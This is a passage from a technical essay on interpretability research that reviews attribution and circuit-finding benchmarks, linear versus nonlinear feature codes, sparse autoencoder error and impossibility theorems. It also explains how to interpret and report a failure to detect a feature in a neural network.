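*ChaosMining* (2024) ranked the methods differently. It mixed inputs that predict the target with noise, and compared the plain gradient with integrated gradients, ablation and one other method. The plain gradient usually identified the predictive inputs best and used the least compute. Ablation did better when the predictive part of an image had a fixed position on a photographic background, and the paper suggests this is because ablation removed whole patches instead of single pixels. Occlusion also removes patches. Both results fit the worked example, where joint ablation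 does well if the researcher knows which units belong together, as neighbouring pixels often do. The paper also suggests that a baseline of zero may explain why integrated gradients did poorly on sound recordings.

A newer test, in *Attribution Through the Decoder* (2026), uses a network whose output is a product, the two-dimensional vector m × (cos θ, sin θ). Separate branches compute the direction θ from the left half of the image and the length m from the right half. An attribution for the direction should therefore give all the credit to the left half.

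Scoring a pixel by combining its effects on the arrow's two coordinates into a single size gives false positives, because the score includes changes in the arrow's length as well as its direction. If the arrow points at 45° and a pixel on the right makes it longer by 0.1, both coordinates grow by about 0.07 and the combined score is 0.1, although the direction hasn't changed. Measuring only the part of the change at right angles to the arrow gives the correct score of zero. Analysts can therefore use the test to distinguish failures caused by the network from failures caused by differentiating the wrong quantity.

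All these tests control where the informative pixels are, but not how the hidden layers store the feature, so they can't replace a test that plants a code inside the network. Benchmarks for tabular data have a similar gap. The one used in *Improved Predictive Performance and Interpretability for Mesomorphic Neural Networks* (2026) has linear, nonlinear and stepwise targets, but its nonlinear target is additive, so it doesn't test products of inputs.

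### Planted circuits and natural variables in language models

The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) compares methods for finding circuits in four public language models and in one model trained for the benchmark to contain a known circuit. The known circuit identifies who receives an object.

For the planted circuit, the researchers measured how well each method's scores separate circuit edges from other edges, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The true circuits of the public models are unknown, so for those models they kept only the highest-scoring edges, at ten circuit sizes, and measured the average gap between the circuit's behaviour and the full model's, where 0 is best. "Paired values" in the table means the replacement activations came from a matching prompt with a different answer.

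| Method | Planted circuit (higher is better) | GPT-2 small, gap | Qwen-2.5 0.5B, gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.44 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Exact patching of each edge, paired values | 0.28 | 0.02 | 0.49 |
| Attribution patching, paired values | 0.73 | 0.03 | 0.15 |
| Attribution patching, average values | 0.78 | 0.29 | 0.18 |
| Integrated gradients on activations, paired values | 0.81 | 0.03 | 0.01 |
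| Learned mask over edges | 0.74 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

Exact patching measures every edge's effect without approximation. It did best on GPT-2 but scored 0.28 on the planted circuit, which is worse than random. Mueller and colleagues mention two possible reasons: they ran it on fewer examples because it is slow, and the effects of removing edges one at a time may not predict the effect of removing many together. Using too few examples would normally push a score towards 0.5 and not far below it, so that can't explain the 0.28 by itself.

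The choice of replacement values also changed the ranking. For attribution patching, average values worked slightly better than paired values on the planted circuit but much worse on GPT-2. The test on GPT-2 favours paired values because it uses them to remove the edges outside the circuit.

Mueller and colleagues use separate measures for two goals that researchers often confuse. One measure scores methods on finding edges that improve performance on the task. The other, shown in the table, scores them on reproducing the model's behaviour, so edges that make performance worse count too. A method that keeps only edges with positive scores can do well on the first measure but badly on the second. Integrated gradients computed along a path between the two inputs had the best average on both.

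The benchmark's other part tests whether a method can find a variable inside a model and change it. When a model adds 17 and 25, for example, it may store whether to carry a one. Replacing that variable with its value from 30 + 47, which needs no carry, should change the answer from 42 to 32. One method learns a set of directions in the activations to find and change such variables. For the carry variable, at its best layer, it produced the expected answers in 65% of tests on Llama-3.1 8B and 35% on Gemma-2 2B. When the variable was the answer to a multiple-choice science question, it reached 99% on Llama and 94% on Gemma.

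A nonlinear code for the carry would explain this gap, but the models may also add numbers without computing a separate carry. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports that, among later entries to the benchmark, methods with nonlinear functions brought substantial improvements. This suggests that directions alone don't capture every variable, though the improvements could also come from flexible functions having more ways to fit the expected answers. The benchmark's tasks differ in subject matter rather than in code, so its rankings can't be turned into detection rates for each code.

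### What planted features leave open

Planted features can be easier to find than learned ones. Casper and colleagues note that networks learn triggers as unusually strong associations, so finding them may be much easier than finding real faults. A feature written into a layer by hand may be the only one using its units, while a learned feature may share its units with many others and have a backup elsewhere in the network. *XAI-Units* (2025), which pairs hand-built networks with synthetic data, warns that results on such networks may not represent real-world performance, and includes trained networks for comparison.

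Detection rates per code also aren't enough to predict what share of a real model's features a method will find, because nobody knows how common each code is. The method that detects 98% of linear codes and 5% of magnitude codes would find about 93% of features in a model where 95% of the features use linear codes and the rest use magnitude codes, but only 51.5% if the two codes were equally common. Researchers can't learn these proportions from a planted test, because they set the proportions themselves.

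Researchers can reduce the gap by training many networks on a task that requires the feature, without specifying the code. They can then identify each network's code with probes and interventions, and group the detection rates by code. BlueDot's practice model shows that this is feasible, as its "country" feature took a nonlinear form that solvers could describe and test. However, this approach is prone to selection bias because it includes only features whose codes researchers can identify, and those may be the ones that attribution methods find most easily.

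Tests on ordinary models don't require planted features, but the features the model uses aren't known in advance. Shah and colleagues ranked pixels by the size of their gradients, then trained one new classifier on only the top-ranked pixels and another on only the bottom-ranked ones. On two sets of photographs, when each classifier got fewer than 40% of the pixels, the one trained on the bottom-ranked pixels was more accurate. This is evidence against using gradient size to find informative pixels in those models. But the new classifiers may rely on pixels that the original one ignored, so the test measures how well the pixels predict the class and only indirectly which pixels the original classifier used.

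## What a failure to detect a feature establishes

Tests with planted features measure how often a method detects a feature known to be present, but on an ordinary model the analyst has only the method's output. Suppose an analyst uses attribution patching to look for the feature "mentions a country" in one layer of a language model, and every unit scores below the threshold. The analyst wants to know how likely it is that the model uses the feature anyway, and which test to run next.

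### Six explanations for a negative result

The result is compatible with any of the following:

1. The layer does not encode the feature.
2. The layer encodes the feature, but the network doesn't use it.
3. The network uses the feature only on other kinds of input. For example, it may need to know that a text mentions a country when it answers a geography question but not when it corrects spelling.
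4. The network uses the feature in a code that the method misses.
5. The network uses several parts that carry the feature, and any one of them is enough, so changing one at a time has no effect.
6. The network uses the feature, but the effect is smaller than the threshold.

Four tests separate these explanations. The first is a flexible probe. The second is a full switch, in which the analyst replaces all the layer's activations, at every position, with those from a matching text that differs in the feature. The third repeats the full switch on a wider range of inputs. The fourth uses exact patching to remove the feature from just one of the parts that carry it.

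| Explanation | Flexible probe | Full switch, tested inputs | Full switch, other inputs | Removal from one part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | Fails | No change | No change | No change |
| Encoded but unused | Succeeds | No change | No change | No change |
| Used only on other inputs | Succeeds | No change | Change | No change |
| Used in a code the method misses | Succeeds | Large change | Large change | Large change |
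| Used redundantly | Succeeds | Large change | Large change | No change |
| Used, but below the threshold | Succeeds | Small change | Small change | Small change |

Any two rows differ in at least one column, and the test in that column distinguishes them. A real case can fit more than one row, such as a redundant feature that also has a small effect.

It is usually best to start with the full switch, which replaces all of a layer's activations. If the switch changes the output a lot, the layer encodes the feature and the network uses it, even if every probe has failed to find it. If the output doesn't change, the network doesn't use the layer's information about the feature on these inputs, however the layer encodes it.

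Two texts that differ in the feature usually differ in other ways too. Replacing "France" with "Friday", for example, changes more than whether the text mentions a country. The analyst should therefore compare the effect of the full switch with that of switches that keep the feature the same, such as "France" to "Spain". The full switch must also cover every place that could hold a backup. In a transformer, the analyst must switch the running total to which all components add their outputs, because switching the output of a single block leaves copies elsewhere intact.

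The analyst can look for effects below the threshold by using more pairs of texts. If the noise in the score comes from differences between independent pairs, using four times as many pairs halves the noise. The analyst can then halve the distance between the threshold and the average control score without causing more false alarms.

The probe is the least conclusive of the four tests, because its failure is itself a negative result. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) note in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* that a quadratic probe may still read a feature that linear probes can't.

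### When stronger probes also find nothing

Nadaf (2026), in *Steerable but Not Decodable*, measured how much the choice of reader matters in six language models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The study used 12 tasks, such as giving a country's capital, a word's first letter or an object's usual colour, which makes 72 combinations of task and model. For each one, Nadaf tried to decode the correct answer from the model's intermediate activations with three readers:

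- The logit lens applies the model's own final normalisation and output layer to the activations of an earlier layer. It needs no training.
- The tuned lens first rescales and shifts each activation by amounts learned for that layer.
- The nonlinear probe is a small trained network with one hidden layer.

A reader succeeded if its ten highest-scoring words at its best layer included the correct answer in at least 10% of examples. The nonlinear probe also had to pass a control.

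| Simplest reader that decoded the answer | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | 61 | 85% |
| Tuned lens | 1 | 1% |
| Nonlinear probe | 5 | 7% |
| None | 5 | 7% |

An analyst who used only the logit lens would have reported 11 negative results, and on these totals the tuned lens and the nonlinear probe would have overturned six of them. The clearest reversal was the first-letter task on the instruction-tuned version of Gemma, where both lenses scored 8% and the probe scored 91%. The totals are slightly inconsistent because Nadaf's list of five cases for the nonlinear probe includes the one that the tuned lens had already decoded, and the lists omit a case in which both the logit lens and steering failed.

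The control tests whether a probe can score well without reading the answer from the activations. For each probe, Nadaf trained a second probe of the same design on the same activations, but with the answers randomly reassigned among the inputs. Nadaf counted the original probe as successful only if it scored at least five percentage points higher than the control.

Without the control, Nadaf would have reported false positives on object colours for all six models. The probe was 82% to 88% accurate on this task, but the control probe scored 88% to 99%. There are only a few common colours, so a probe that lists the ten most frequent ones is usually right, whatever the object. On Gemma's first-letter task, the control scored only 35%, so the probe's 91% still counts as evidence that the activations encode the first letter.

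Because this probe failed the control, it gave no evidence that the activations contain the colour, though they still might. The logit lens had no such control. Prompting for an object's colour may put common colours among the ten highest-scoring words for any object, so some of the 61 successes could also be false positives.

To steer the models, Nadaf averaged the activations on prompts with 15 worked examples of a task and subtracted the average on prompts without examples. Adding this difference, called a function vector, to the activations on new prompts made the models perform the task in all five cases where no reader could decode the answer.

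These five cases are not confirmed misses, because the study applied the readers to runs without the function vector. The model may have computed the answer only when steered, so the activations in those runs may not have contained it. The study also counted steering as correct if the answer appeared anywhere in a few generated tokens, but scored the lenses only on their predictions for the answer's first token. On the capital-city task in one version of Llama, steering reached 88% accuracy, while the logit lens applied to the steered activations did not exceed 7.8% at any layer. At the last layer, the logit lens gives the model's own prediction for the next token, so some of this gap probably comes from correct answers that begin a token or two later.

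### How common nonlinear codes are

The chance that a linear reader has missed a feature depends on how often networks use nonlinear codes. Lee and colleagues distinguish a strong form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which directions represent every feature a network uses, from a weak form, in which directions represent some of them. A single counterexample would disprove the strong form, and the survey lists several besides the circles and rings described in the first section, including spirals for the numbers in two-digit addition and for the periodic table.

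The weak form is compatible with almost any finding, so it doesn't help an analyst judge a negative result. Barez and colleagues call the hypothesis a useful approximation that holds in some settings. They cite the success of linear probes, steering along single directions, and sparse autoencoders, which describe each set of activations as a sum of a few learned directions.

We can't estimate the share of nonlinear codes by counting published examples, because researchers choose which features to study and most use linear tools, which are more likely to find linear codes. Lee and colleagues counted 612 papers that named the hypothesis by December 2025, and they say that a substantial fraction simply assume it to justify using linear tools. One study in their survey found linear representations for relations between words that often occur together, such as countries and capitals, but none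 for rarer pairs, such as companies and their chief executives. The share of linear codes may therefore depend on how common the chosen features are in the training data.

### Curved geometry and linear readability

A linear probe can detect some features even when the activations lie on a curve, as they do in many of the counterexamples. Suppose the seven days of the week are equally spaced on a circle of radius 1. The projection onto Monday's direction is 1 for Monday, 0.62 for Sunday and Tuesday, and lower for the other days, so a linear probe with a threshold of 0.8 detects "is Monday" without error. Another linear probe can detect "is at the weekend", because Saturday and Sunday are neighbours. But no linear probe can detect "is Monday, Wednesday or Friday" without error, because no straight line separates those three days from the other four.

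A probe can also read a feature perfectly along a direction that is wrong for interventions. *A Phenomenology of Neural Geometry in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) gives the example of a value t stored as (t, cos t, sin t), which traces a helix. A probe can read t exactly from the first coordinate. If the output is the second coordinate, changing t from 0 to π moves the activations from (0, 1, 0) to (π, −1, 0) and lowers the output by 2. An analyst who changes only the first coordinate, where the probe reads t, gets (π, 1, 0) and misses this effect because the intervention left the second coordinate unchanged.

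*The World Inside Neural Networks*, by the interpretability research company Goodfire, makes a strong case for curved geometry and calls the evidence for it "abundant and undeniable". In its main example, a small model predicts images of a car in a valley, and the activations for different positions of the car lie along a curve. Moving the activations along this curve moved the car smoothly in the predicted images. Moving them in a straight line between two positions gave garbled images and sometimes made the car jump to another place.

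In a separate post on vision models, Goodfire reports that most concepts in the models it studied are multidimensional. Linear probes can still detect some multidimensional concepts, such as the circle of weekdays, so this finding doesn't mean they would miss most of the concepts in these models. Goodfire also notes that "linear" has several definitions, some of which allow curved geometry.

Some circles may reflect correlations in the training data rather than a special code. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained a small network to compress and reconstruct lists showing which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage. The network's directions for the 12 months formed a circle. The researchers got the same circle by applying a standard statistical method to the word lists, without a neural network, because months that are close together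 in the year tend to occur in the same passages.

In this network, each month is a separate feature with its own direction, and these directions are arranged in a circle. Overlap between the directions of correlated words can help reconstruct the words. For example, "December" is evidence for "Christmas", so it helps if their directions are similar. The researchers call the arrangement linear superposition when a linear decoder can still recover each feature accurately.

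The geometry also depends on how many dimensions the network has, even when the correlations stay the same. With 12 artificial features correlated in a cycle, the network arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than 6 dimensions. With 6 to 10 dimensions, it put them in opposite pairs, and with 12 it gave each one a direction perpendicular to the others. Prieto and colleagues propose a separate explanation for curved geometry that appears without correlations.

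### What sparse autoencoders leave unexplained

An analyst can train a sparse autoencoder without choosing the features first, so it offers a different kind of evidence. Its reconstruction of the activations is never perfect, and nonlinear codes are one possible reason. *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders* (Engels, Smith and Tegmark, 2024) splits the reconstruction error in Gemma and Llama models into a part that a linear function of the activations can predict and a remainder, called nonlinear error.

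The linear part was about half of the error, but ranged from 15% to 72% across autoencoders. For middle layers, autoencoders with more directions had less linear error but about the same nonlinear error, when the number of directions active at once was held fixed. When the researchers replaced the activations with reconstructions, both parts of the error raised the prediction loss in proportion to their size. A new autoencoder trained on the nonlinear error reconstructed its input less accurately than one trained on the linear error, and its features were less interpretable.

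Later work suggests that part of the linear error comes from features that general-purpose autoencoders lack the capacity to represent. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained autoencoders on about 195,000 medical questions instead of general text. These autoencoders explained 15% to 20% more of the variation in the activations, and the remaining error was smaller and more purely nonlinear.

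An autoencoder can produce nonlinear error from a linear code, so the error is not a reliable measure of nonlinear codes. Suppose a feature lies along one direction with values from 0 to 1, and the autoencoder outputs zero for values below 0.5 and reproduces the rest exactly. The error then equals the feature's value when that value is below 0.5 and is zero otherwise, which no linear function can match.

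A feature with a nonlinear code can also add nothing to the nonlinear error. An autoencoder can reproduce the three points of the magnitude code exactly with two directions, one for each sign, even though a linear probe can't detect the feature. The nonlinear error therefore doesn't give an upper or a lower limit on the share of features with nonlinear codes.

### The case that networks mostly read linearly

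A nonlinear code takes more computation to read than a linear one. A later component can read a linear code with one weighted sum, but reading a magnitude code also takes two ReLUs and a second weighted sum. If many components need the feature, each has to repeat this work, or one has to convert the feature to a linear code for the others. Training may therefore favour linear codes for widely used features.

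*Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) makes the related argument that representations become linear because the layers that read them are linear. To test this, it trained a two-layer transformer on division modulo 97, a type of arithmetic with 97 possible answers, and replaced the usual linear output layer with a small nonlinear network. The nonlinear network reached about 95% accuracy, while a linear probe trained on the same activations reached only about 20%.

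The experiment supports the claim that the form of the reader affects the code. But it also shows that a network can use a nonlinear code when the reader is nonlinear. The blocks that read a transformer's intermediate layers contain nonlinear functions, and only the last layer feeds directly into a linear output layer, apart from a normalisation in between. Lee and colleagues similarly point out that two well-known theoretical arguments for linear codes apply only to the last layer.

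Garg and colleagues infer that each layer must do more than extract individual features. A layer can in principle hold exponentially many linearly accessible features, but the next layer has only one linear probe per neuron.

The argument for linear codes is therefore strongest near the output and for features that many components use. It is weaker for an intermediate feature that only one block uses, like "country" in BlueDot's practice network. None of this evidence reliably establishes what share of features have nonlinear codes, so an analyst should calculate the consequences of several possible shares.

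### The chance that an undetected feature is used

In a hypothetical example, a network uses 1,000 of 2,000 candidate features. An attribution method detects 95% of the used features that have linear codes, but only 10% of those with other codes. It also falsely detects 5% of the unused features.

Suppose a fifth of the used features have nonlinear codes. The method misses 40 of the 800 linear features and 180 of the 200 nonlinear ones, or 220 in total. It correctly reports nothing for 950 of the unused features. Of the 1,170 negative results, 220 are misses, so an undetected feature has about a 19% chance of being used.

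If four fifths of the used features have nonlinear codes, the method misses 10 linear ones and 720 nonlinear ones. The chance that an undetected feature is used is then 730 out of 1,680, or about 43%. The negative result barely lowers the analyst's initial estimate of 50%.

The same calculation for any starting probability is

P(used | not detected) = p(1 − d) / [p(1 − d) + (1 − p)(1 − f)],

where p is the probability before the test that the network uses the feature, d is the detection rate averaged over codes, and f is the false-alarm rate. In the two examples, d is 78% and 27%.

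| Probability before the test | After a negative result, one fifth nonlinear | After a negative result, four fifths nonlinear |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3% | 8% |
| 50% | 19% | 43% |
| 90% | 68% | 87% |

The bottom row applies when we already have good reason to think that the network uses the feature, for example because its answers change when the feature changes in the input. A negative result at one layer is then more likely to be a miss than a correct finding, even if most codes are linear. This assumes that the 90% refers to use at that layer, since the network could use the feature elsewhere.

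The calculation also helps the analyst choose the next test, because several negative results from similar methods can add very little evidence. When a fifth of the used features have nonlinear codes, 180 of the 220 missed features are nonlinear. Suppose a second linear method misses the same 180, detects 95% of the other 40, which are linear, and falsely flags 5% of unused features, independently of the first method. After a second negative result, the chance that the feature is used falls only from 19% to 17%. If the second method instead detects 90% of the features that the first one missed, whatever their code, the chance falls to about 2%.

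### What a test with no misses shows

The detection rates in this calculation have to come from tests on networks with planted features, and a small number of tests can't establish a very high rate. Suppose a method detects the planted feature in all 60 test networks. If its true miss rate were 5%, the chance of no misses in 60 tests would be 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. Miss rates above about 5% are therefore implausible at the 95% confidence level.

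If a method has no misses in n tests, the 95% upper confidence bound on its miss rate is about 3/n (the rule of three). For 60 tests, that bound is about 5%, and a single miss raises it to about 8%.

The bound applies only to the codes the researcher tested. If all 60 networks used a linear code, the test gives no bound for magnitude or product codes. If the researcher divided the 60 networks equally among four codes, each code has 15 tests and a bound of about 18%. Lowering all four bounds to 5% takes 240 networks in total.

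The tests also have to be independent. Running 60 texts through one network doesn't give 60 independent tests, because the network stores the feature the same way each time. The bound applies to planted features, which may be easier to find than learned ones.

### The impossibility theorems

The probability calculation assumes that a detection rate measured on some networks applies to others. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that no such rate holds across all networks for an important group of methods. The theorems concern a network's inputs, such as pixels or a patient's measurements, rather than features stored in its activations.

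The theorems cover methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its scores add up to the change in output from the baseline. Linearity here means that if the output is a sum of separate functions, one for each input, then each input's score depends only on that input's function. Integrated gradients has both properties, as does SHAP, a popular relative of the Shapley–Shubik method.

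The user wants to know how the output responds to a small change in one input, for example whether it stays the same or rises. Three simple networks, each with a single input x, show why a complete score can't answer this. In each, the baseline is 0 and the input under study is 1.

| Network | Output at 0 | Output at 1 | Slope near 1 | Complete score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
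| C | 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 |

Network A is flat everywhere. Network B falls from 0 to −0.1 as x goes from 0 to 0.9, then rises with a slope of 1. Because each network has only one input, a complete method must assign that input the whole difference between the outputs at 1 and 0. Networks A and B therefore both score zero, although only B responds to small changes near 1. Network C is also flat near 1, but it scores 5 because its output changes elsewhere.

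Bilodeau and colleagues prove that if the range of allowed networks is rich enough, then for any behaviour near the input and any attribution score, some network has both. Building such a network only requires bending the function outside the region of interest, which ordinary ReLU networks can do. A rule that uses only the score can't distinguish networks that have the same score but behave differently. Its lowest detection rate over all the networks that have the behaviour is therefore no higher than its highest false-alarm rate over those that don't, which is no better than guessing.

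A score of zero therefore doesn't imply that the output is insensitive to an input. The paper cites a study of clinical trials that made this inference, treating Shapley values near zero as evidence that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival.

These worst-case results show that a user needs further assumptions about the network to rely on the scores, which may still be informative for some networks. To test whether the scores are more reliable on trained networks, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight datasets. They used the scores to predict whether the output would go up or down as an input increased, and whether it was sensitive to the input at all. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing on both tasks. Plain gradients and two other local methods could do better on simple tables of data, but on images every method was close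 to guessing.

The theorems don't rule out using attribution methods in a linear model, where most of them give the right answer, or using the gradient for very small changes, where it is reliable, as it is for all three networks in the table. For larger changes, the user can intervene by specifying the question and evaluating the network at many different values of the input. The theorems also don't apply to attribution patching or single ablations, because the scores from these methods don't have to add up to the total change, but these methods have the other failures described in earlier sections.

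Integrated gradients measures the change from a baseline, which corrects the gradient's error in flat regions but can make the method fail on small changes. An analyst who reports that an input has no effect therefore has to say which change they mean.

Correlated inputs create further problems. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that scores for individual inputs can fail even on very simple functions when the inputs include one group of correlated features. It also proves that scoring whole groups, which resembles joint patching, can avoid this.

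*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking of strongly correlated inputs can be faithful, stable and complete at once. If two inputs carry the same information, one trained network may rely on the first and an equally accurate one on the second. A ranking that is faithful to each network must then differ between the two. A correct finding that one network ignores an input may therefore not hold after retraining.

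### How to report a negative result

"The model does not use the feature" claims more than a single negative result can support. A report should name the method, the codes it can detect, the inputs, the threshold and the detection rate. With invented numbers, it might read:

> Attribution patching found no unit in layer 12 of this model with a score above 0.2 logits for the feature "mentions a country". We averaged absolute scores over 330 pairs of news sentences that differ in whether they mention a country. At this threshold, the method raised false alarms in 5% of control networks. In tests with planted features whose effects were at least 0.5 logits, it detected 57 of 60 linear codes and 6 of 60 magnitude codes. We did not test product codes.

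A reader can repeat the calculation above using the rates from this statement and their own values for the starting probability and the share of nonlinear codes. The statement also shows that product codes and effects below 0.5 logits remain untested.

Whether a feature is detected depends on the inputs and the location in the network as much as on the method. Lee and colleagues argue that a claim about linear representation is well defined only for a particular model, layer, definition of the feature and dataset. In their example, a set of word embeddings solved 75% of the analogies in one test but fewer than 30% in a larger one. Similarly, a negative result on news sentences may not hold for recipes or computer code.

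A full switch supports a stronger statement because it doesn't depend on the code. If switching the whole layer between matching texts changes the output by no more than 0.1 logits on any pair, the analyst can report that bound and conclude that the network makes little or no use of the feature at this layer on these inputs. The result doesn't show whether the layer encodes the feature.
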